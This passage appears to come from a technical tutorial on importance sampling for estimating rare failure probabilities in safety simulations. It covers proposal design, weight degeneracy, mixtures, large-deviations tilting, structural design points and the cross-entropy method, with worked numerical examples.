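Suppose a single disturbance Z has a standard normal distribution and the system fails when Z is above 4. The failure probability p is known to be 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the methods easy to compare. Crude Monte Carlo needs (1 − p)/(0.01p) draws, or about 3.2 million, for a relative error of 10%.

Now draw from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred at 4. Half the draws fail. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

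w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

A draw at 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and a draw at 5 has a weight of 0.000006. To find the variance, start with the mean of the squared contribution, F(x)w(x)², under q. Since w(x)q(x) = p(x), this is the integral of w(x)p(x) from 4 upwards. The exponent in that integral is 8 − 4x − x²/2, which equals 16 − (x + 4)²/2, so

mean square = e¹⁶ × P(Z > 8) = 8.89 million × 6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ = 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

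Dividing by p², which is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, gives 5.51. Subtracting 1 gives the variance of one draw relative to p², so an estimate from n draws has a relative error of √(4.51/n). The error falls to 10% at n = 451, about 7,000 times fewer draws than crude Monte Carlo needs.

The advantage grows as failure becomes rarer. Lam shows that the number of draws needed grows polynomially with the threshold when the proposal is centred at the threshold, but exponentially with crude Monte Carlo. For a threshold of 10, the same calculation gives about 1,200 draws instead of 1.3 × 10²⁵.

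### Scarce failures and uneven weights

The variance has two sources, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a study of rare language model outputs. Let r be the probability that a draw from q fails. Let c² be the variance of the weights among failing draws, divided by the square of their mean. Then

relative error² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + c²/r]

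The first term measures how scarce failures are under the proposal, and the second how uneven their weights are. Moving the proposal further into the failure region reduces the first but can increase the second. For the event Z > 4:

| Proposal | Share of draws that fail | Scarcity term | Unevenness term | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (crude Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 31,573 | 0 | 3.2 million |
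| Normal centred at 4 | 50% | 1.00 | 3.51 | 451 |
| Normal centred at 5 | 84% | 0.19 | 6.91 | 710 |
| Normal centred at 6 | 98% | 0.02 | 31.7 | 3,175 |
| Exponential starting at 4, rate 4 | 100% | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The normal distribution centred at 6 produces failures almost twice as often as the one centred at 4, but needs seven times as many draws for the same accuracy. Most of its failures are near 6, while most real failures are just above 4, so its few draws just above 4 have much larger weights than the rest. The share of runs that fail is therefore a poor measure of a proposal's quality.

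The exponential proposal, which Owen sets as an exercise, does so well because it has nearly the same shape as the normal distribution's tail. An estimate from a single draw has a relative error of about 10%. Few real systems have failure regions simple enough for a proposal to match this closely.

### Proposals for runs that unfold in steps

In most safety simulations, x is a sequence of disturbances, so the proposal has to say how to draw the next disturbance in each state. Let h(s) be the *chance of failure from a state*: the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure if all further disturbances come from the nominal distribution. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 once the run has ended safely. Elsewhere it is the average of its values one step later:

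h(s) = Σ p(x | s) h(s′)

where the sum covers all possible disturbances x, and s′ is the state that x leads to. The state must include everything that affects the rest of the run, such as the time left and the controller's memory.

The ideal proposal then draws each disturbance with probability

q*(x | s) = p(x | s) h(s′) / h(s)

The proposal q*(x | s) favours disturbances in proportion to how much they raise the chance of failure. The equation for h(s) guarantees that these probabilities sum to one. The weight for one step is p(x | s)/q*(x | s) = h(s)/h(s′). Multiplying these ratios along a run cancels every intermediate value and leaves h(s₀)/1, the failure probability from the starting state. Every run therefore has the same weight, so q* is the zero-variance proposal written step by step. Mathematicians call it Doob's h-transform, as *Variational approach to rare event simulation using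 least-squares regression* (2019) explains.

Suppose a vehicle takes three sensor readings, loses each with probability 1%, and fails if it loses at least two. The failure probability is 0.000298. The ideal proposal changes the loss rate depending on the earlier readings, so no fixed rate can match it. For the first reading, it raises the probability of a loss from 1% to 67%. If that reading is lost, it sets the probability for the second to 50%. If the first reading arrives, the vehicle fails only if both of the others are lost, so the proposal sets the probability for each to 100%. Once two readings are lost, failure is certain and the proposal returns to the nominal 1%.

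Ridder (2010), in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems*, points out that these step probabilities cannot be used directly because they require the unknown values of h. At the starting state, h(s₀) is the failure probability itself. Computing h exactly can also be infeasible. For GPT-2 Small, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, Yang and colleagues calculate that the sum over ten-token outputs has about 10⁴⁷ terms.

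An approximation to h can still be useful. *Effective Approximation of Zero-Variance Simulation in a Reliability Setting* (2007) describes this approach for reliability models. The approximation should capture how h changes from one state to the next, but it can be too high or too low by a constant factor, because the factor cancels when the step probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

### Why weights degenerate in long runs

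The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p(x | s)/q(x | s) at each step, so small differences between the proposal and the ideal multiply. In a long run, a few draws can end up with nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

nₑ = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

It equals n when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when a single draw dominates.

Owen gives the example of estimating how often a software project of ten tasks takes more than 70 days. Each task takes an exponentially distributed time, some tasks can run in parallel, and the project takes about 18 days on average. Since 70 is about four times the average, Owen first multiplied the mean duration of every task by four. With 10,000 draws, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one draw had 43% of the total weight.

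Multiplying one exponential task's mean by four makes the average squared weight 16/7, or about 2.3. For ten independent tasks, it is (16/7)¹⁰, or about 3,900. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, which reduced the average squared weight to about 27. With 200,000 draws, the effective sample size was 7,470, and the estimated probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with crude Monte Carlo.

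The number of disturbances is therefore less of a problem than altering the ones that have little to do with the failure. To see this in the normal example, keep the rule that the system fails when Z is above 4, and add further standard normal disturbances that have no effect on the system. The proposal centres Z at 4 but also, mistakenly, shifts each of the others by half a standard deviation. Each irrelevant shift multiplies the average squared weight by e^0.25, or 1.28:

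| Irrelevant disturbances shifted | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 451 |
| 10 | 6,600 |
| 20 | 82,000 |
| 35 | 3.5 million |
| 50 | 148 million |

With 35 irrelevant shifts, importance sampling is worse than crude Monte Carlo, and with 50 it needs 47 times as many draws. With 50 shifts, the irrelevant disturbances multiply the weight by a factor with a mean of exactly 1 but a median of only 0.002, so most draws count for almost nothing and the estimate depends on a few very large weights. An engineer could easily make this mistake by making every gust in a hundred-step simulation slightly stronger.

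The effective sample size for a failure probability estimate is better calculated from the failing draws alone, because safe draws count as zero in the estimate, whatever their weights. With 450 draws from the normal distribution centred at 4, this gives about 82. Including the safe draws would usually reduce it to only a few, because a safe draw at 2 has a weight of 1, thousands of times larger than any failing draw's.

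When nₑ is computed from the failing draws only, the estimated squared relative error is 1/nₑ − 1/n. An effective sample size of 100 therefore corresponds to a relative error of about 10%, as 100 observed failures do in crude Monte Carlo. Owen points out that the derivation of the effective sample size formula treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes, although in importance sampling the two are linked. The formula also uses only the failures that were drawn, so it cannot reveal a failure mode the proposal misses.

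### How many draws are enough

The variance is not always a good guide to the number of draws required. It can be enormous because of draws so rare that they would almost never appear, even when most samples give a good estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, base their answer on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* instead, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a failure probability, it is

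D = the average of ln[q*(x)/q(x)] over draws from the failure distribution q*

They show that roughly e^D draves are necessary and sufficient for the estimate to be close to p in relative terms. In crude Monte Carlo, q*(x)/q(x) is 1/p for every failure, so e^D is 1/p, as expected. For the normal proposal centred at 4, e^D is about 4. Estimates only begin to be reliable at around e^D draws, and 10% precision takes more.

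The theorem guarantees a good estimate only when n exceeds e^D by a factor large enough to cover the usual variation in ln[q*(x)/q(x)]. With the 50 irrelevant shifts, e^D is about 2,200, but one standard deviation of this logarithm corresponds to a factor of nearly 40, so the sample needed could be hundreds of thousands. The variance calculation gives a requirement of many times 1.5 million.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces this range with an exact condition on the ratio q*(x)/q(x), where x is a failure drawn from q*, as it would arise in real use. As failures become rarer and the sample size n grows, the estimate's relative error goes to zero if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with n, with probability approaching one. A typical real failure must therefore not have a weight large enough to dominate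 the estimate.

They apply this to failure regions beyond a flat boundary, such as Z > 4. Their proposal is the normal distribution closest to q* in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same mean and variance as the failure distribution. As the threshold rises and failures get rarer, D approaches about 0.42, so the number of draws needed for convergence stops growing.

But the variance of the weights is infinite. For Z > 4, the closest normal distribution has a mean of 4.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22, so its tail falls much faster than the nominal distribution's. A draw at 6 would have a weight of about 1.5 million, while the probability being estimated is 0.00003. Such a draw would almost never appear, because it is eight standard deviations from the proposal's mean. Beh and colleagues conjecture that crude Monte Carlo may converge faster once n is large enough for both methods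 to converge.

A tester can't use either result to choose a sample size in advance, because calculating D requires knowing the failure distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that people use importance sampling because they don't know that distribution.

### Mixtures that keep weights bounded

A simple safeguard against extreme weights is to take some of the draws from the nominal distribution. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, calls this a defensive mixture. If a share α of the draws comes from the nominal distribution and the rest from q, the combined proposal is

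q_mix(x) = α p(x) + (1 − α) q(x)

Since q_mix(x) is at least αp(x), the weight p(x)/q_mix(x) is never more than 1/α, or 10 when α = 0.1. This protection requires few extra draws when q is already good. For the normal proposal centred at 4, the number of draws needed rises from 451 to 512.

The guarantee is weak when failures are rare. A weight of 10 is still more than 300,000 times the failure probability in this example. The variance bound in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) implies that a defensive mixture needs at most about 1/α times as many draws as crude Monte Carlo. With the 50 irrelevant shifts and α = 0.1, that means at most 32 million draws instead of 148 million. This limit is still ten times the number of draws crude Monte Carlo needs, and importance sampling is meant to reduce that number.

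A mixture can also combine several proposals, each aimed at a different failure mode. Owen mentions electrical grids with around 5,000 ways to fail. The tester may not know which proposals are good, and a bad one could waste draws or increase the variance. In 2000, Owen and Zhou found a way to limit the damage, and He and Owen give a proof.

Under the mixture, the ratio qⱼ(x)/q_mix(x) has a mean of exactly 1 for each component qⱼ. If the sample average is 1.1, the sample contains too many draws from the region that qⱼ favours. The method uses regression to adjust the estimate for these discrepancies. Statisticians call quantities with known means that are used this way *control variates*.

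Let σⱼ² be the variance of a single draw's contribution when only component j is used, and αⱼ the share of draws from that component. With the best regression coefficients, the variance of the adjusted estimate is at most

σⱼ² / (nαⱼ), for whichever component makes this smallest

The result is therefore at least as good as using only the draws from the best component, even if the tester doesn't know which one that is. With five components in equal shares, the variance is at most five times what it would be if every draw came from the best component. With 5,000 components it could be 5,000 times as large, so He and Owen also show how to choose the shares. The variance is a convex function of the shares and the regression coefficients together, so an optimizer cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The tester can estimate good shares from a preliminary sample and use them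 for the main sample.

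## The most likely failure as a guide to sampling

A mixture protects the tester only if at least one of its components reaches the failures that matter, so the tester still has to find good components. The most likely failure path can suggest one. Rare-event theorists built proposals around such paths long before adaptive stress testing appeared in 2015. Blanchet and Lam (2011), in *Rare Event Simulation Techniques*, count Siegmund's *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests* (1976) among the early examples and list later applications to insurance and queues.

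### Why rare failures stay close to the cheapest path

These proposals are based on the theory of *large deviations*, the branch of probability that studies how quickly extreme outcomes become improbable as noise weakens. Suppose the disturbances in a simulation are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance ε. A sequence of disturbances then has a density proportional to exp(−C/ε), where C is half the sum of their squares. The most likely failure path is therefore the failing sequence with the smallest C.

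Suppose a path's density is proportional to exp(−C/ε), where ε sets the noise strength, and that the most likely failure has C = 1 while a different kind of failure has C = 1.1. When ε is 0.1, the second has 37% of the density of the first. When ε is 0.01, it has 0.005%. As the noise weakens further, almost every failure happens close to the most likely failure path, and the failure probability shrinks roughly like exp(−C*/ε), where C* is the lowest value of C among failures. A proposal that often produces runs near that path therefore resembles the failure distribution. The theory gives only the exponent and leaves out a factor that can easily be ten or more, so the tester still has to sample to estimate the probability.

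### Exponential tilting

*Exponential tilting* is the standard way to turn the cheapest path into a proposal. For a run made of independent steps, it multiplies the probability of each step x by e^(θx) and rescales the result:

p_θ(x) = p(x) e^(θx − ψ(θ)), where ψ(θ) = ln E[e^(θX)]

Here E is the average under the nominal distribution, and a positive θ makes large steps more common. Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its spread, so the normal proposal centred at 4 in the earlier example was a tilt with θ = 4.

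Over n steps that add up to S, the weights multiply to

w = e^(−θS + nψ(θ))

Suppose the run fails when S is at least na, for some a above the average step. If θ is positive, no failing run has a weight above e^(−n[θa − ψ(θ)]). This bound is tightest at the θ that maximizes θa − ψ(θ), and setting the derivative to zero gives ψ′(θ) = a. Since ψ′(θ) is the average step under the tilted distribution, this tilt makes the average value of S equal to the failure threshold, na.

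The probability p shrinks like e^(−nI(a)), apart from factors that change more slowly, where I(a) is the maximum of θa − ψ(θ) over θ. The mean squared contribution of a draw is at most e^(−2nI(a)), so it shrinks nearly as fast as p², and the number of draws needed for a fixed relative error grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/p. Blanchet and Lam call this property weak efficiency, or asymptotic optimality. Under strong efficiency, the number of draws needed stays bounded however rare the failure becomes.

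Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, uses the example of getting at least 85 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. Biondini first simulates a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, then asks what the best bias would be. The rule above gives 85%, and the exact binomial probabilities confirm it:

| Probability of heads in the proposal | Draws for 10% relative error |
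|---|---|
| 50% (crude Monte Carlo) | 410 trillion |
| 70% | 299,000 |
| 85% | 537 |
| 90% | 2,040 |

The large deviations formula e^(−nI(a)) on its own would give 1.8 × 10⁻¹², more than seven times too high.

The coin example also shows that a "path" in this theory describes a group of disturbance sequences rather than a single one. Every sequence of 100 fair tosses has the same probability, so a search for the most probable failing sequence would not favor 85 heads over 100. Most failing runs have close to 85 heads because far more sequences have close to 85 heads than close to 100, and the rate function I(a) accounts for the number of sequences. With weak normal noise, the most probable sequence is also the path that minimizes the rate function, so the simpler formula is enough.

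Siegmund studied runs whose length is also random, as in a *sequential test*, which adds up evidence until the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. He wanted to estimate the probability of crossing the upper limit when the average step is downward. A run that stops after T steps has weight e^(−θS + Tψ(θ)), which generally varies with T. Siegmund chose the positive θ for which ψ(θ) = 0, which removes T from the formula. He proved that this choice is asymptotically optimal as the upper limit moves further away.

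Suppose, for example, that a drone moves one metre towards a wall with probability 0.4 at each step and one metre away with probability 0.6. It fails if it gets 40 metres closer before it gets 5 metres further away. Siegmund's tilt swaps the two probabilities, so each step towards the wall has a weight of 2/3 and each step away a weight of 3/2. Failing runs all have exactly 40 more steps towards the wall than away from it, so they all have the same weight, (2/3)⁴⁰. About 87% of the tilted runs fail, and the failure probability is 7.9 × 10⁻⁸. Estimating this probability with a relative error of 10% takes 15 runs, compared with 1.3 billion for crude Monte Carlo. If the wall were 80 metres away, 15 runs would still be enough.

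Tilting requires the average of e^(θX) to be finite, which rules out disturbances with heavy tails, such as some insurance claims. Blanchet and Lam explain that with heavy tails, a rare total usually comes from a sudden jump, whereas with light tails it builds up gradually from many slightly unusual steps. For heavy-tailed disturbances, a proposal that makes every step a little larger would therefore generate the wrong kind of failure.

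### The design point in structural reliability

Structural engineers use a geometric version of the same idea to estimate the chance that a bridge or an offshore platform fails. They transform the uncertain loads and material strengths into independent standard normal variables. The joint density of these variables depends only on the distance from the origin and decreases with it, so the most likely failing point is the one nearest the origin. Engineers call this point the *design point* and its distance from the origin the *reliability index*, β.

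The *first-order reliability method* replaces the real boundary between safety and failure with a flat one that touches it at the design point. The failure probability is then the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds β, which is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ for β = 4. The method needs an optimizer to find the design point but no random sampling.

The first-order estimate is exact only if the boundary is flat. Suppose there are 100 standard normal disturbances, and the system fails when the first exceeds 4 plus 0.005 times the sum of the squares of the others. The design point is still at distance 4, so the first-order estimate doesn't change. But the squares of the other 99 disturbances add up to 99 on average, so the first typically has to exceed about 4.5. The true failure probability is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the first-order estimate is nearly nine times too high.

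Importance sampling can correct this error. The usual proposal is a standard normal distribution centred on the design point. Each draw has weight exp(β²/2 − βz), where z is how far the draw lies from the origin in the direction of the design point. In the curved example, this proposal reaches a 10% relative error with about 680 draws, compared with 451 for a flat boundary.

### The design point in high dimension

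It may seem surprising that a proposal built around one point works with 100 disturbances, because typical failing runs lie far from that point. In the flat-boundary example, the system fails when the first disturbance exceeds 4, and the others have no effect. The design point has 4 as its first coordinate and 0 for the rest. In a failing run, the other 99 coordinates are ordinary standard normal draws, whose squares add up to about 99, so the run lies about √99, or roughly 10 units, from the design point. The density at the design point is about 3 × 10²¹ times greater than at a typical failing run, but the region around it has so little volume that no simulation would ever produce a run close to it.

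The shifted proposal still needs 451 draws, the same as with one disturbance. Its draws also lie about 10 units from the design point, because the shift changes the first coordinate and leaves the other 99 with their nominal distribution. Those 99 coordinates have the same densities in p(x) and q(x), so they cancel in the weight, which is exp(8 − 4x₁) however many coordinates there are. The sampler uses the design point only to set the direction and size of the shift.

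The result is very different if the tester also concentrates the draws around the design point. The next table keeps the first coordinate centred at 4 with a standard deviation of 1, but narrows the other 99:

| Standard deviation of the other 99 coordinates | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 451 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 |
| 0.8 | 83 billion |
| 0.7 | infinite variance |

Narrowing the proposal by a fifth in each irrelevant coordinate causes the same kind of problem as shifting it, and makes the proposal far worse than crude Monte Carlo. The same thing can happen when a tester resamples too closely around a path found by a search.

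Lambros Katafygiotis and Konstantin Zuev used this geometry in 2008 to explain why importance sampling often fails in high dimension. They also questioned how meaningful the design point is when the system is strongly nonlinear. With the curved boundary, for example, raising the factor from 0.005 to 0.05 leaves the design point where it was, but failing runs then have a first coordinate of around 7 and unusually small values for the rest. The first-order estimate is too high by a factor of several billion, and draws centred at 4 seldom fail. High dimension is a problem mainly when many coordinates each have a small effect on whether the system fails.

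### Best paths in highly reliable systems

The ideal step-by-step proposal uses h(s), the unknown probability of reaching failure from state s. In a system with discrete states, h(s) is the sum of the probabilities of all paths from s to failure. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2008), in *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting*, replace this sum with its largest term, the probability of the most likely path.

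L'Ecuyer and Tuffin model machines whose components fail rarely and are quick to repair. They estimate h(s), the probability that a system in state s fails completely before it returns to full working order. If each link between states has length −ln p(x | s), the most probable path to failure is the shortest one, and standard algorithms can find it. The probability of that path always underestimates h(s), usually by more the further s is from failure. To correct for this, they raise the approximation to a power below 1. They choose the power at the starting state so that the result matches a rough estimate from preliminary runs, and let it rise towards 1 as the system gets closer to failure.

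They tested the method on a system with three types of component, which fails when any type has fewer than two working copies. The parameter ε sets how fast components fail relative to repairs. For this system they added up three paths, one for each type of component failing repeatedly. Their reported variances imply the following numbers of runs for a 10% relative error:

| Copies of each type | ε | Failure probability | Approximation from best paths | Runs, best paths | Runs, corrected | Runs, crude Monte Carlo |
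|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 9,600 | 1 | 38,000 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² | 4 | 3 | 6 trillion |
| 12 | 0.1 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 million | 420,000 | 1.7 billion |

An older rule, *balanced failure biasing*, gives component failures a fixed share of the probability at each step, typically half, regardless of which failures lead towards a breakdown. With 12 copies and ε = 0.001, it produced an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ when the true probability was 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸, while the proposal based on best paths gave the right answer.

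L'Ecuyer and Tuffin also proved how the relative error behaves as ε shrinks and repair rates stay fixed. In this limit, h(s) shrinks like some power of ε in each state. If the approximation shrinks with the same power in every state, the relative error stays bounded. The step weights then cancel along the run much as they do for the ideal proposal, so every typical failing run has a weight of the same order as p. Using only the single best path is enough to achieve this. If the approximation adds up all the *dominant* paths, those with the lowest power of ε, its ratio to h(s) approaches 1 and the relative error goes to zero.

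*Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) automates this. A forward search from the starting state explores only the states that are no harder to reach than system failure, measured in powers of ε, and their neighbours. A backward search from failure then adds up the probabilities of the dominant paths from each of these states. If a simulated run leaves the explored region, the program returns to the nominal distribution. For one fault-tolerant control system with 1.9 trillion states, the search had to cover only 116 states and 2,928 neighbours.

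The procedure must also handle loops. For example, if a repair crew waits until two machines are broken, the system can cycle many times between two states without any rare event. Each pass multiplies the weight by another factor, so the bound on the relative error no longer holds. Path-ZVA detects such loops and replaces them with the exact probabilities of leaving them in each direction.

On a fault-tolerant database, two minutes of crude Monte Carlo estimated the proportion of downtime to within 8.1%, and Path-ZVA estimated it to within 0.2% in about the same time. Sampling was unnecessary for three of the four repair strategies that Reijsbergen and colleagues compared on another database, because an exact numerical solver typically took less than a second. The fourth strategy repairs components in the order they fail, which creates more than two billion states. It was the only case where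 Path-ZVA produced an answer that neither the solver nor crude Monte Carlo could.

Reijsbergen and colleagues found that the method is less effective when a system is reliable because it has many spares. Such a system has huge numbers of paths that are each slightly less likely than the most likely one, and their combined probability can exceed its probability unless ε is very small. This is probably why the system with 12 copies and ε = 0.1 needed millions of runs. A value of ε just below 1 also makes the algorithm concentrate on the most likely path and neglect others that are almost as likely.

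Later methods try to approximate h(s) without relying on a few best paths. For networks with unreliable links, *An Adaptive Zero-Variance Importance Sampling Approximation for Static Network Dependability Evaluation* combines a rough underestimate based on minimal cuts (the smallest sets of links whose loss disconnects the network) with a rough overestimate based on minimal paths (the smallest sets of links that keep it connected). Preliminary runs determine how to average the two. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis* uses cuts and paths in a similar way for industrial systems that also have continuous variables, such as temperature.

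### When there is more than one way to fail

Spare components create many paths to failure that resemble the most likely one. A different failure mode can do more damage to the estimate, even if it is much less likely. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) constructed cases in which the rare event can happen in more than one way and the tilt recommended by large deviations theory performs worse than crude Monte Carlo. In some of these cases the variance grows as the event becomes rarer, and in others it is infinite.

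A small change to the normal example shows how this happens. Suppose the system fails when Z is above 4 or below −4.5. The most likely failure is at 4, so the tester centres the proposal there. The second failure mode accounts for 9.7% of the failure probability but lies 8.5 standard deviations from the proposal's centre. A draw at −4.5 would have a weight of e²⁶, or about 200 billion. Such draws make the variance so large that reaching a 10% relative error would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ draws, compared with fewer than three million for crude Monte Carlo.

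In practice, the tester would never see one of those draws. A few hundred simulations would give a stable estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, below the true value of 3.51 × 10⁻⁵. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because the almost impossible draws would give overestimates large enough to offset the usual underestimates on average.

Here too, an estimate can be good despite a huge variance. If the second failure region began at −10, the variance would still be about 280 times that of crude Monte Carlo, but the region's probability would be less than 10⁻²³, so missing it would not noticeably affect the estimate. The quality of the estimate depends on the share of the failure probability that the proposal cannot reach, and that share cannot be determined from the most likely failure path.

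Glasserman and Wang address this problem by giving explicit weight to the less likely paths. In the example with thresholds at 4 and −4.5, drawing half the samples from a normal distribution centred at 4 and half from one centred at −4.5 reduces the number of draws needed to about 810. To do this, the tester has to know about both failure modes beforehand.

The best direction can also change during a run. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling*, developed proposals that adjust the tilt as the run proceeds. They treat the choice of tilt at each step as a control problem whose goal is to keep the variance low. The problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, but a function that satisfies a simpler inequality is enough, provided it has the right value at the starting state.

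Blanchet and Lam illustrate the method with a random walk in two dimensions. Both coordinates drift downward by 1 per step on average, and the run fails if either one climbs to a distant barrier. The most likely way to reach a barrier is for that coordinate's drift to reverse. At the start, both barriers are equally far away, so the proposal divides the tilt equally and neither coordinate drifts. As soon as one coordinate gets ahead by chance, the proposal shifts the tilt towards it. With a lead of two units, that coordinate receives 98% of the tilt. The estimator is strongly efficient, but designing it requires knowing where both barriers are and how unlikely the walk is to reach each of them.

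## The cross-entropy method and other adaptive proposals

The proposals described so far require the tester to know where the failures are, or to have a model simple enough for an algorithm to find the most likely path. The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from the simulation runs themselves. It draws a batch of runs, picks the ones that came closest to failure, moves the proposal towards them, and repeats. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, trace the method to Rubinstein's papers of 1999 and 2001, which built on an earlier algorithm that minimized the variance of the estimate directly.

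### Fitting a proposal to the failures

The tester chooses a family of distributions q(x; v) that differ only in their parameters v, such as normal distributions with different means. The method then searches for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the failure distribution q*. This divergence, D(q*, q), is again the average of ln[q*(x)/q(x; v)] over draws from q*.

Only q(x; v) depends on the parameters, so minimizing D is the same as maximizing the average of ln q(x; v) over real failures. This is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution to data, applied to failures.

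Drawing from q* is usually impractical, so the method draws from some other proposal and weights the results. It maximizes Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) ln q(xᵢ; v), with F and the importance weight w as defined earlier. For many common families, including normal and exponential distributions described by their means, the solution is a weighted average of the failing draws:

v = Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

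Minimizing the variance has no such simple formula and generally needs complicated numerical optimization, as de Boer, Kroese and colleagues point out in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (2003).

The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The earlier system fails when Z is above 4 or below −4.5. If a proposal produced only the failures above 4, D(q*, q) would be infinite, because some real failures have zero probability under the proposal. D(q, q*) would be only 0.10, making the proposal look almost perfect, because it averages over the proposal's own draws, and none of those fall below −4.5.

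The method's direction therefore favours covering all the failures, but the result also depends on the family of distributions. Among normal distributions with any mean and spread, the closest to q* has a mean of 3.36 and a standard deviation of 2.65, which is wide enough to reach both regions. It needs about 2,500 draws for a 10% relative error, while the two-part mixture described earlier needs about 810. If the standard deviation is fixed at 1, the best mean is still 3.36, but draws below −4.5 almost never occur, so the same relative error requires about 8 × 10¹⁴ draws.

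### Raising the level in stages

The weighted average is useless if none of the draws fail, which usually happens when the first batch comes from the nominal distribution. The method avoids this problem by using a *level function* S(x), which measures how close a run came to failure. It first fits the proposal to a more likely event and then makes the event rarer.

1. Start with the nominal distribution as the proposal.
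2. Draw N runs from the current proposal and rank them by S(x).
3. Set the level at the score reached by the top fraction ρ of the runs, typically between 1% and 10%. If that is past the real failure threshold, use the real threshold.
4. Refit the parameters to the runs at or above the level, using the weighted formula.
5. If the level is still below the real threshold, go back to step 2.
6. Otherwise, draw a new sample of N₁ runs from the final proposal and calculate the usual importance sampling estimate.

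Kroese and colleagues suggest about 1,000 runs for each fitting round and 100,000 for the final sample. Because the final sample doesn't reuse the fitting runs, a badly fitted proposal increases the variance of the estimate but does not bias it, provided the proposal can still produce every kind of failure. Splitting methods also use rising levels, but they use them to decide which runs to copy.

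The normal example with a threshold of 4 is simple enough to work through by hand. Let the family be normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, let S be Z itself, and set ρ to 10%. Assume the batches are large enough to ignore random error.

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Score exceeded by the top 10% | Level used | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
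| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4 | 4.23 |

In round 1, the top 10% of nominal draws lie above 1.28 and average 1.76. In round 2, the draws come from a distribution centred at 1.76, so the top 10% lie above 3.04. The weights correct for the shift, so the new mean is 3.32, the average of *nominal* draws above 3.04. In round 3, the top 10% lie above the real threshold of 4, so the level is set to 4 and the new mean is 4.23.

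The final proposal needs about 450 draws for a 10% relative error. A proposal with a mean of about 4.12 gives the lowest variance and needs 447, so minimizing the divergence instead adds almost no draws here. With three fitting rounds of 1,000 runs each, the total is about 3,450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for crude Monte Carlo.

Letting the standard deviation change too would not help, because the method would then converge on the narrow distribution that Beh and colleagues studied, whose weights have infinite variance.

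### Finding out which disturbances matter

The method is more useful when there are several disturbances and the tester doesn't know which of them cause failures. Kroese and colleagues consider a project of ten tasks, each taking an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 1, and estimate the probability that the project takes longer than 20. Five rounds raised the level from 7.05 to 20. The final proposal multiplied the mean durations of three tasks by about four, but multiplied another task's mean by only 1.2. That task is on only one path through the project, and the path has only two tasks, so the task seldom causes a long delay.

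The algorithm found which tasks to lengthen, whereas Owen had to choose them by hand in a similar example, though the search took five rounds and 500,000 draws. A final sample of a million draws gave a failure probability of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 2%. A million draws of crude Monte Carlo produced three failures and a relative error of about 60%.

Fitting a proposal can also save a lot of computing time. De Boer and colleagues estimated the probability that the shortest route through a network of five links is longer than 2. Five fitting rounds of 1,000 draws each and a final sample of 100,000 gave 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Crude Monte Carlo needed 100 million draws for the same precision and took about 6,350 seconds instead of three.

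The method is less reliable when it has many parameters to fit. Kroese and colleagues estimate the probability that at least 48 of 80 independent events occur, when each has a probability of 10%. The true value is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. Their proposal gives each event its own probability, so each round must fit 80 parameters using only the best 100 of its 10,000 draws. A typical final estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%, which puts the true value more than five estimated standard deviations away.

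They got a much better result by drawing from the failure distribution with *Markov chain Monte Carlo* and fitting the proposal to those draws. This method moves from one failure to another by changing part of the run at a time. It draws failures in proportion to their natural probability, so the fit needs no levels or weights. With 10,000 draws for fitting instead of 50,000, the typical estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with a relative error of 1%. However, the tester has to find a failure first, and the chain has to be able to move between all the important failure modes.

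### The optimiser of the same name

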